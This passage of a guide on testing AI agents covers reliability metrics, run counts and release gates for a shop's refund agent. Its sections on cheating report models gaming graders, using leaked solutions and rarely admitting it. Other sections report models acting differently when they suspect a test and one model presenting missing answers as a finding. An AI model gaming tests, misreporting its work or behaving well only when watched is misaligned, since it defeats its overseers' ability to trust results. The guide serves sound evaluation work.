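With these limits, the agent can spend at most 40,300 euros a day, almost all of it in refunds. If the shop can't afford that loss, it has to reduce the daily refund total or require approval for smaller payments, because lowering the model budget won't help. Permissions matter too, which is why Singapore's framework recommends giving an agent only the tools its task needs. An agent that can't rent a server needs no server budget, and nobody has to watch for alerts about one.

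## Repeated runs, reliability and thresholds

Caps and permissions apply to every run, whatever the agent does. Most other evidence that an agent meets a requirement comes from test runs, and an agent that handles a request correctly in one run may get it wrong in another.

### What a single run misses

An agent that correctly refunds a cracked kettle four times in five will probably pass a single test of that request. The pass shows that the agent can handle the request, but not how often it will. Scores on the same task can vary greatly between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 on another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70.

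A total score can hide these differences because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent attempted 32 test scenarios five times, and its overall score hardly moved (a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100). Yet it passed 15 scenarios every time and failed one every time, while its results on the other 16 varied. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 50 repeated tasks. Between 18 and 46 per cent of them changed score, depending on the model, but the average over all tasks rose by 0.03 at most.

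An agent's total score can still vary enough between runs to mislead a buyer. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, even at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. A reported improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise. According to the calculations in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a tester needs about 9 runs per task to detect a gain of two points and about 36 to detect a gain of one.

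The problem is worse if the requirement covers every attempt. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business tasks and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 per cent of attempts but completed only 47.5 per cent of the tasks all 20 times, a gap that single runs can't reveal. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89 per cent of the tasks at least once and succeeded in 51.7 per cent of attempts, but it completed only 10.9 per cent of the tasks every time.

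### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats reliability as separate from the success rate. It defines twelve metrics for four dimensions of reliability, which it takes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long had to show that a system behaves predictably.

| Dimension | Metric | What the tester examines |
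|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure in repeated runs of a task |
| | Actions | Which kinds of action the agent takes, and how often |
| | Order | The sequence of those actions |
| | Resources | Variation in cost, time and calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools fail |
| | Environment | Success when data formats or field names change |
| | Wording | Success when the instructions are rephrased |
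| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| | Brier score | The gap between confidence and outcome in each run |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of runs without a violation |
| | Harm severity | How serious the violations are |

The paper evaluates 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents answered 165 questions from GAIA and handled 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The evaluation left out τ-bench's other airline tasks, which contain errors. The paper specifies five runs per task, at a temperature of zero where the model allows it. Further runs added rephrased instructions, tool faults and changed data formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100,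 and GPT-4o searched the traces for violations.

**Consistency.** If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of the runs of a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)².

For four successes in five runs, the score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Five successes score 1 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the metric means little without the success rate. The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but a small number of runs often splits unevenly by chance, so it would average 0.2 over five runs and 0.33 over three.

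The February 2026 preprint used a different formula, so its outcome-consistency scores aren't comparable with the current ones. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the old formula gave 0 to any task with both successful and failed runs, even if four out of five succeeded.

The metrics for actions and order compare pairs of runs. Suppose the refund agent looks up the purchase, opens the policy and pays in one run, but opens the policy first in another. The runs contain the same actions, so they score 1 for actions. Turning one sequence into the other means replacing two of the three steps, so they score 0.33 for order.

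For resources, the tester calculates the coefficient of variation (CV) of each quantity, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean, and averages the CVs. The score is *e*^(−CV), where CV is that average. Three runs that cost 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 dollars have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so the CV is 0.2 and the score is about 0.82. Runs that cost 40, 50 and 60 dollars would get the same score.

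Each robustness score is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. If the refund agent completes 90 per cent of requests as originally worded and 81 per cent after rephrasing, its robustness score for wording is 0.9.

**Predictability.** An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds about 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence. To measure this, the tester sorts runs into groups by reported confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and success rate, weighted by group size. Suppose the agent reports 90 per cent confidence in half its runs and succeeds in 70 per cent of them, and reports 60 per cent confidence in the other half and succeeds in 60 per cent of them. The average gap is 0.1, which is subtracted from 1 to give a calibration score of 0.9.

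Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. An agent that reports 80 per cent confidence in every refund, and gets 80 per cent of them right, is perfectly calibrated. But because every rating is the same, the shop can't use them to choose which refunds to review, and the agent's discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

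The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Safety stays outside it.

### Small gains over two years

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, while accuracy, their term for goal completion, rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The table gives results for three models on the airline tasks, from Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku.

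| | Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | GPT-5.2 (2025) | GPT-5.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Consistency of actions | 0.760 | 0.857 | 0.883 |
| Consistency of order | 0.613 | 0.754 | 0.815 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
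| Brier score | 0.380 | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Runs without a violation | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Claude 3 Haiku failed most tasks but has nearly the same outcome consistency as GPT-5.5, because it usually failed the same tasks in each run. The paper specifies five runs per task, but its percentages fit three, or 78 runs in all. 62 successes in 78 runs is 79.5 per cent, and no number of successes in 130 runs gives that figure. With three runs, a score of 0.829 means that the runs agreed on 21 of the 26 tasks, and 0.761 means that they agreed on 19, so the gap between the two models is only two tasks.

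Agents in the study tended to choose similar actions in each run but in a varying order. Part of this difference follows from how the metrics are defined, since two runs with the same order necessarily contain the same actions. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can solve a task in more ways.

Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but several did much worse on GAIA when questions were rephrased. However, the fault test was fairly mild. It disrupted 20 per cent of calls, but according to the published outline of the procedure, the test software retries each disrupted call up to three times, with a higher chance of recovery each time, so a lasting error would reach the agent in only about 2 per cent of calls.

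Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. The Brier scores give buyers reason for caution even about the better results. If GPT-5.5 had reported its average success rate of 79.5 per cent as its confidence after every airline task, it would have scored 0.837. Its actual ratings scored 0.844, so they were barely more informative than that average.

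Recent models also broke fewer rules. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 5 of the 78 runs and GPT-5.2 in 4, compared with 50 for Claude 3 Haiku. The remaining violations were only slightly less severe, averaging 0.60 for GPT-5.5 and 0.70 for Haiku on the study's scale, where a medium violation counts 0.5 and a high one 1. The most common violations were financial, such as wrong charges and refunds, which is a concern for a shop with a refund agent.

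### How far the conclusion holds

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how one compares the two scales. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on the airline tasks rose by 19 points and overall reliability by only 0.08, but reliability started much closer to its maximum. Accuracy closed almost half of its remaining gap to 100 per cent, and reliability closed about two fifths of its gap to 1, so the two improved at a similar pace on these tasks. The GAIA results are better evidence for the claim.

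In *New Paper*, a summary of the February version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slower progress isn't necessarily slow. A linear extrapolation of their results at the time would have reached perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt that progress will be linear, because they expect the step from 99 to 99.9 per cent to be about as hard as the step from 90 to 99.

The study has other limits. It used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and another scaffold could produce a different profile. It used a language model to judge violations, and the model can make mistakes. The choice of metrics and their equal weighting are partly subjective. Running the agents at a temperature of zero may also make them look more consistent than they would be at their best-performing settings.

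Measuring reliability separately from accuracy is useful because two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail. If an agent always gets one kind of request wrong, its operator can have people take over those requests, but people can't anticipate random failures. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails would need no separate reliability measurement, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

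They estimate that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accuracy before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. That range is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the shop's volume makes it plausible. At fifty thousand runs a month, 99 per cent accuracy leaves 500 failures a month, 99.9 per cent leaves 50, and 99.999 per cent leaves one every two months.

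Consistency isn't always desirable. An agent that suggests names for a new product should give different answers each time, so Rabanser and colleagues let users leave out metrics that don't suit the task.

### How many runs a threshold needs

Suppose the shop wants to show that its agent breaks a rule in fewer than 1 per cent of runs. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of *n* independent runs without a violation would be 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5 per cent at 299 runs. After 299 clean runs, the shop can therefore claim a rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, meaning that an agent at or above that rate would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time.

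If the shop allows one violation, it has to add the chance of seeing exactly one:

0.99^*n* + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99^(*n* − 1) ≤ 0.05.

This takes about 475 runs. The same calculation gives approximate numbers for other thresholds.

| Violations in the test | Runs to support a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 95 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 125 | 630 | 6,300 |

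The longer test is less likely to fail a good agent. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent would fail the 300-run test about 26 per cent of the time, because one failed run is enough, but would fail the 475-run test only about 8 per cent of the time.

The shop has to choose between the tests before it starts. If it plans 300 runs but extends them to 475 after seeing one violation, and passes the agent if it sees no more, an agent with a true violation rate of 1 per cent gets a second chance to pass. This raises its probability of passing from 5 to about 7.5 per cent, and further extensions would raise it again.

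The same method applies to success rates. A result of 49 successes in 50 runs supports only the claim that the true success rate is at least 91 per cent. To support a claim of at least 98 per cent, an agent would need about 150 runs without a failure. GPT-5.5's 5 violations in 78 runs are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 13 per cent, even if all 78 runs were independent.

### Five runs of one task are not five tasks

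Those 78 runs were not independent, because they covered only 26 tasks. If an agent misreads the policy on gift vouchers, it will probably misread it in every run of a voucher request. A second run adds some information about that request but very little about requests for kettles.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. For *M* tasks with *N* runs each, the variance of the average success rate is

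*v* / *M* + *q* / (*N* × *M*),

where *v* measures how much the true success rates differ between tasks and *q* how much the runs of a single task vary. More runs per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average success rate was 48 per cent with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct figure.

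Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect on 16 models that solved 99 programming problems five times each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80 per cent of the problems. The median correlation between runs of the same problem, *ρ*, was 0.744. A standard formula, the design effect, shows how much this inflates the variance when there are *R* runs per problem:

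1 + (*R* − 1) × *ρ* = 1 + 4 × 0.744 ≈ 4.

Each model's 495 runs were therefore only about as informative as 124 independent runs for predicting its performance on new problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14 per cent. These models wrote single answers rather than acting as agents, but *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* found a similar correlation of 0.78 for one agent.

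The shop could make this mistake with its violation test. Suppose it writes 60 requests, runs each one five times and sees no violations in 300 runs. If violations are as strongly correlated as those results, the test gives only about as much information as 75 independent runs, which supports a claim that the violation rate is below roughly 4 per cent, not 1 per cent. Changing the customer's name in each copy wouldn't help, because the agent would still face the same problem. To support the 1 per cent claim for its customers in general, the shop needs 300 requests that differ in ways that could affect the agent's behaviour, drawn fairly from the kind of request the claim covers.

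Repeated runs are more useful when the claim concerns a fixed list of tasks, such as ten procedures that the agent must always carry out correctly. Differences between tasks then add no uncertainty, and each further run makes the result more precise. Repetition is also the only way to find out which requests the agent handles inconsistently.

Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with two or three runs per task to estimate the correlation, then spending the rest of the budget on new tasks. On their benchmark, the best number of runs per task was about 0.53 times the square root of the ratio between the cost of a new task and the cost of a run. If writing a new request cost 16 times as much as running one, the best number would be about two runs per request. The shop could run 500 different requests once to estimate its violation rate, then repeat 50 of them several times to see how stable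 the results are.

Dependence between failures also affects safeguards. Suppose one agent makes a forbidden payment in 1 per cent of runs, and a second agent that reviews the payments misses 1 per cent of forbidden ones in tests. If the failures are independent, multiplying the two rates gives one undetected payment in 10,000 runs. But if both agents use the same model, they may misunderstand the same clause, and the rate could be much closer to 1 per cent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying such rates without evidence of independence.

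### Why serious violations need their own condition

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely in 99 per cent of runs and causes a catastrophe in the rest would still look good. They report safety separately, as

1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations).

GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4 per cent of the airline runs, with an average severity of 0.60, so it scores 1 − 0.064 × 0.60 = 0.96. This score is also an average and can hide the same kind of difference. A low-severity violation counts 0.25, so an agent that commits 40 in 1,000 runs, perhaps by forgetting to mention a delivery fee, scores 0.99. An agent that commits 10 high-severity violations in 1,000 runs, perhaps by paying refunds to strangers, also scores 0.99. A shop might accept the first agent but would have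 to reject the second, so it should check the number of serious violations before any score.

Averages are especially unreliable when a few failures cause most of the harm, which Pan and colleagues describe as common for agents. Suppose one run in 10,000 triggers a fault that pays out the shop's whole daily refund limit of 40,000 euros. The expected loss is 4 euros per run, but 500 test runs have a 95 per cent chance of never triggering the fault, which would make the measured loss zero. At 50,000 runs a month, the shop should expect the fault about five times.

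Testers can improve their chances of finding serious failures by concentrating on the situations most likely to cause them, as engineers do when they test a component under extra heat or load. The shop does this with its 500 requests that invite the agent to exceed its refund limit. The resulting violation rate applies only to difficult requests, so the shop can't present it as the rate for all customers. Pan and colleagues also advise retesting the affected parts after any change to the model, instructions or tools.

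*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) takes a similar approach to scoring. It keeps the metrics separate and has evaluators set a minimum acceptable result for each before the runs begin. The shop could require a completion rate of at least 90 per cent and allow minor errors in fewer than 1 per cent of runs, but fail any agent that makes a single unapproved payment above 200 euros.

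## Checking that a score means what it seems to mean

Running an agent more times reduces random error, but it can't correct a fault in the test. If the expected answer to a task is wrong, an agent that handles the task properly will fail it in every run. A tester has to find out how the test produced a score before relying on it.

### Wrong answer keys

In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong expected answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out of their reliability study and compared the results with those from the full set. Accuracy was considerably higher without the faulty tasks, and almost all agents scored better on predictability and safety. Calibration improved most, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key marks it wrong. Consistency and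 robustness did not reliably improve, perhaps partly because an agent that fails a faulty task in every run still counts as consistent.

Cao and colleagues found three design flaws in τ-bench while reading airline runs by hand, though each affected only a few cases. Some tasks don't account for a legitimate way to solve the customer's problem. In some of these tasks, the checks also conflict, because one written in plain language accepts the alternative while the database comparison fails any run that changed the data. The third flaw is that the simulated customer sometimes ends the conversation in the same message that confirms an action, so the agent has no chance to carry it out and the run may pass by accident.

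When every agent fails a task, the shop can test the answer key by having an employee do the task by hand with the agent's tools. If the employee also fails, either the employee or the key is wrong, and a colleague who knows the policy can usually tell which.

### An agent that does nothing

Errors in an agent's favour are harder to notice because few people question a pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, found one by testing an agent that does nothing, which scored 38 per cent on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6 per cent on its retail tasks. It passed tasks where the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, because the correct outcome is an unchanged database.

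The idle agent behaves identically every time, so its score is the same for any number of attempts. In tests by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 completed 44 per cent of the airline tasks in all four attempts, Kimi-K2-Thinking 28 per cent and Mistral-Large-3 18 per cent. On this measure of reliability, the idle agent would have scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3.

The shop's refund-limit test has the same weakness. An agent that never replied would make no unapproved payments, so it would pass all 500 requests. The shop should therefore run every test with an idle agent first. Since the idle agent passes this one, the shop also requires the agent to deal with the request, either by asking a colleague for approval or by explaining why it can't pay. For checks that look for a required phrase or number, the shop can use a second dummy agent that sends every customer all the data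 it can find, because some checks will accept that as an answer.

A buyer can't assume that someone else has done this work. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* summarised eight benchmark reviews by the research group Epoch AI (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Epoch had verified one benchmark and judged three to be flawed. The other four did not provide enough information for a verdict.

### Passing the grader without doing the task

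Some agents pass tests by satisfying the grader without doing the task. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched the records of its past tests for such cases. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, distinguishes solution contamination, in which the agent obtains information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring.

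| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Solution contamination | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Solution contamination | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Grader gaming | At least 0.2% |
| CAISI's internal CVE-Bench (software vulnerabilities) | Grader gaming | At least 4.8% |

The first three figures would hardly change a score. The last one could reverse the ranking of two models a few points apart. It also matters more when success is rare. If agents had been marked successful in 24 per cent of those runs, at least one in five of those successes would have been false.

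Attempts to cheat seem to be widespread. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reviews runs from AISI's cybersecurity tests and reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not try more often, so AISI suspects that the details of a model's training matter more than its ability. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model was so persistent that it set off a security alert. AISI reads the transcripts behind all its published capability results and knows of no cheating that it missed in them. Reading transcripts takes time, and it doesn't always make a test's results usable. For example, AISI reports that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator.

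Evaluators need to read the trace even if they also ask the agent whether it cheated. When asked about their cheating, the models in AISI's tests described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Some models may have misunderstood the rules, which is one reason to follow CAISI's advice to state in the instructions what is off limits.

NIST warns that spot checks can miss rare behaviour. For example, if 0.3 per cent of runs contain cheating, a random sample of 50 traces has an 86 per cent chance of including none of those runs. Software or an LLM judge should therefore screen all the traces, and people should read the ones it flags. A tester can also include a few tasks that no honest run can complete, because any pass on such a task must be false.

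How much of this checking a company needs depends on the agent's tools. NIST points out that an agent that can write and run code has many more ways to find an unintended solution. The refund agent has few, because its four tools are fixed. If the shop also used an agent to maintain its website, that agent's test results would need much closer checking.

### Behaving differently when tested

A model may recognise that it is in a test and act accordingly. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This weakens the evidence from such tests, because the model may behave well only because it suspects it is being tested. It also leaves few runs for comparison, since only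 about 20 in 500 would show how the model acts when it doesn't raise the possibility.

A model that suspects it is being tested hasn't necessarily changed its behaviour. To show that it has, researchers have to vary what the model believes, and their results conflict.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers induced it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post, found a similar effect in a small experiment. In a task designed to tempt models into a forbidden shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. Adding a statement in the prompt that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the share to 7 per cent. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57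 to 53 per cent. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, tested this change in a single environment and calls the findings tentative.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared six models in safety tests and in real use, on long tasks where the agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured moved the results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. The gap was largest for the models that most often described the test's purpose incorrectly.

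These findings are compatible if behaviour depends on what the model thinks the test is for. In peralice's experiment, the model read that it was being tested and also that its behaviour was under observation. A refund agent may refuse a doubtful claim if it suspects a test of its honesty, but pay the claim if it suspects a test of its helpfulness. The agent can therefore behave better or worse in a test than in real use, so the shop can't correct the score by subtracting a fixed margin.

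Counting the traces in which a model mentions a test can't rule the problem out, because a model may act on a suspicion that it doesn't express. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* examines this possibility. It found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than on how realistic the scenario was. For the shop, choosing requests that a customer would really make may matter more than inventing convincing names and addresses.

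*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists several remedies, including keeping information about tests out of training data and suppressing the awareness itself. Only the model's developer can apply most of these, but any company can make its tests resemble real use. The shop can replay past customers' messages on a copy of its systems, then repeat them with an added sentence saying that this is a test of compliance with the refund policy. If the agent breaks fewer rules with the sentence than without it, its conduct depends on what it believes about the test. An unchanged result is only mildly reassuring, since the agent may have suspected a test both times.

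### Distance from real work

Even a sound test may be easier than the job it stands for. Benchmarks favour tasks that software can grade, and much of a job can't be graded that way. To investigate the difference, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on what its staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch graded the results by hand with the criteria it applies to employees, so that a score of 100 per cent meant it would be willing to hand over the task.

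The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues regard that as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. The criteria the models met may also have been the easier ones. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22 per cent of its runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was studying. Checking only that the agent had run an experiment and reported a result would not have revealed the mistake.

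Epoch repeated the study with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Fable scored 17 points higher on the work tasks. A company that chose between them by the index would have missed that difference.

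"None on any task" slightly understates what the models can do. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes tasks once a model can do them, the remaining ones will always make models look bad. The study also covers only one small research organisation, whose standards may be higher than those of many employers.

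A broader comparison, the Remote Labor Index, also shows a large gap, but it is closing quickly. The index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and people compare each agent's work with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects. The best agent at the index's launch did so on 2.5 per cent.

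The shop can copy Epoch's method on a small scale. It could take 50 complaints the agent handled and 50 that staff handled, remove the names and have a supervisor grade them all by the standard for a new employee. If the agent completes 92 per cent of requests in the automatic test but the supervisor would accept only 70 per cent of its cases, the test is missing something the shop cares about. The supervisor's comments on the rejected cases should show what it is.

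### When a metric becomes a target

A metric is useful because it rises and falls with something harder to measure, but it loses its value once people make it a target, which economists call Goodhart's law. Suppose the shop counts a complaint as resolved if the customer doesn't write again within a week. That is a fair sign of a satisfied customer as long as nobody is trying to raise the number. But if the shop starts paying its supplier for each resolved complaint, the supplier gains from anything that discourages customers from writing back, such as a closing message that makes the decision sound final. The resolution rate then goes up, but customers are no better off.

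The same thing can happen without any bad intent. Suppose the shop tries 20 versions of the agent's instructions on the same 100 requests and keeps the version with the highest score. If all 20 have a true success rate of 90 per cent and their results vary independently, the highest score will average about 95 per cent. The extra five points are luck and will not carry over to new requests. The more versions the shop tries, the larger this illusory gain becomes.

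Model developers face the same temptation on a larger scale. Hong and colleagues compare models trained for a particular benchmark to school students taught to pass the SAT. Rabanser and colleagues warn that their own reliability metrics have a similar weakness, because a developer could raise the scores without fixing the causes of failure. They recommend generating new variants of each task, for example by renaming fields, reordering a tool's output or introducing faults. These variants help reveal when an agent has learned the answers to one version of the test.

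The shop can also track a second measure that the supplier has no reason to influence, such as the number of customers who dispute a charge with their bank. If the resolution rate rises while disputes stay level or increase, the rate probably no longer measures what the shop wanted it to.

### A short list of checks

OpenAI uses several methods to judge its models, including fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that each method falls short somewhere. A company with one agent needs a shorter programme, and these checks fit into a few days' work:

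- **Run the dummies.** Put an idle agent and an employee through a sample of the tasks before testing the real agent. The idle agent should fail, and the employee should pass.
- **Read sampled traces from both piles.** Passed runs can reveal false successes, and failed runs can reveal wrong answer keys. Someone who didn't build the test should do the reading.
- **Keep some tasks hidden.** Developers should never see the held-out tasks or their individual results. If the score rises on the open tasks but not on the hidden ones, the agent has probably not improved. Each decision based on the hidden tasks gives something away, so the shop should regularly replace some of them with recent requests.
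- **Change what the agent knows about the test.** Repeat some requests with a sentence that names the purpose of the test, and compare the results.
- **Have a supervisor grade real cases.** Use the standard for staff, and hide who handled each case.
- **Compare the test with deployment records.** Suppose the refund tool refused 3 unapproved payments in 300 test requests above the limit, but 18 in 300 live requests of the same kind. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Either real customers ask in ways that the test didn't cover, or the agent behaves differently with them, and the 18 traces are the place to find out which.

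## Using the measurements to approve, restrict or stop an agent

Once the shop trusts its test results, someone has to decide what the agent may do. A release gate is a set of measured conditions that an agent must meet before it gets more freedom to act. The shop writes down the conditions, and the consequence of missing each one, before it runs the tests.

### A gate for the refund agent

Suppose the shop wants to let a new version of its refund agent pay refunds of up to 50 euros without approval. It tests the agent on 100 refund requests, five times each, and separately on the 500 requests that invite it to exceed the 200-euro limit. All the results in this example are invented.

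| Condition | Threshold | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | At least 85% of runs, with 95% confidence | 455 of 500 runs (91%) | Yes |
| Unapproved payments above 200 euros | None in the 500 limit requests | None; the tool refused 3 attempts | Yes |
| Other rule violations | Fewer than 1% of runs, with 95% confidence | 1 in 500 runs | No |
| Log completeness | Every payment has a matching entry; a stranger can reconstruct at least 57 of 60 runs | 380 of 380 payments; 58 of 60 runs | Yes |
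| Spending | At most 10 cents per success, with the 0.50-euro cap in force | 6.8 cents | Yes |

The single violation was a refund of 38 euros for a lamp that had arrived 33 days earlier, three days past the limit. If the 500 runs were independent, one violation would support a claim that the true violation rate is below 0.95 per cent, and the agent would seem to meet this condition too.

But the shop tested only 100 different requests, and runs of the same request tend to have the same result, so the cautious method is to count requests instead of runs. The agent broke a rule at least once on 1 of the 100 requests, so the shop can claim only that this happens on fewer than 4.7 per cent of requests. The violation rate per run can't be higher than that share and may be much lower, but the shop can't tell from this test. Completion still passes after allowing for the repeated runs, because its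 lower limit is about 87 per cent.

The shop therefore releases the agent but keeps human approval for every refund. The agent looks up the order, checks the policy and proposes a payment, and an employee approves or rejects it. At 400 refunds a day and 1.50 euros per review, the reviews cost 600 euros a day, so the shop has reason to settle the question quickly.

The approval queue can supply the missing evidence, because most proposals concern a different customer and problem. The shop draws 475 of them at random over four weeks, so that one faulty batch of kettles doesn't dominate the sample. A second colleague checks each against the policy without seeing the first colleague's decision. If at most one proposal breaks a rule, the agent meets the 1 per cent threshold. The shop has to leave the agent unchanged during those weeks, since it would have to restart the count after any change.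 It also has to accept that an agent with a true violation rate of 0.2 per cent would fail this test about one time in four.

### Stricter thresholds for more freedom

The 1 per cent threshold comes from the loss the shop can accept, which is 3,000 euros a month. If each violation costs the full refund, the expected loss is

*L* = *N* × *v* × *m* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of refunds a month, *v* the share that break a rule, *m* the share of violations that nobody stops before payment, and *h* the average loss that remains after the shop has tried to recover the money.

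The shop makes 12,000 refunds a month, averaging 50 euros. Of these, 8,000 are for 50 euros or less and average 25 euros. The other 4,000 average 100 euros. Suppose a colleague who reviews refunds catches 90 per cent of the violations and the shop never recovers a wrong payment. The highest acceptable violation rate depends on how much the agent may do alone.

| Mode | Highest acceptable rate | Different requests needed, with one violation allowed |
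|---|---|---|
| A colleague approves every refund | 5% | 95 |
| The agent pays up to 50 euros alone | 1.25%, rounded down to 1% | 475 |
| The agent pays up to 200 euros alone | 0.5% | 950 |

The test result of 4.7 per cent is low enough for the first mode but not for the other two. If planted errors showed that the colleague caught only half of the violations, the acceptable rate for the first mode would fall from 5 to 1 per cent, and the agent wouldn't qualify for release even with approval.

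Thresholds should also be stricter for actions that are hard to undo. If the shop paid refunds as store credit, it could cancel the credit for up to a week. If it recovered 80 per cent of the wrong refunds this way, the acceptable rate in the last mode would rise from 0.5 to 2.5 per cent. A card payment is harder to recover than store credit, and a deleted customer record may be impossible to restore.

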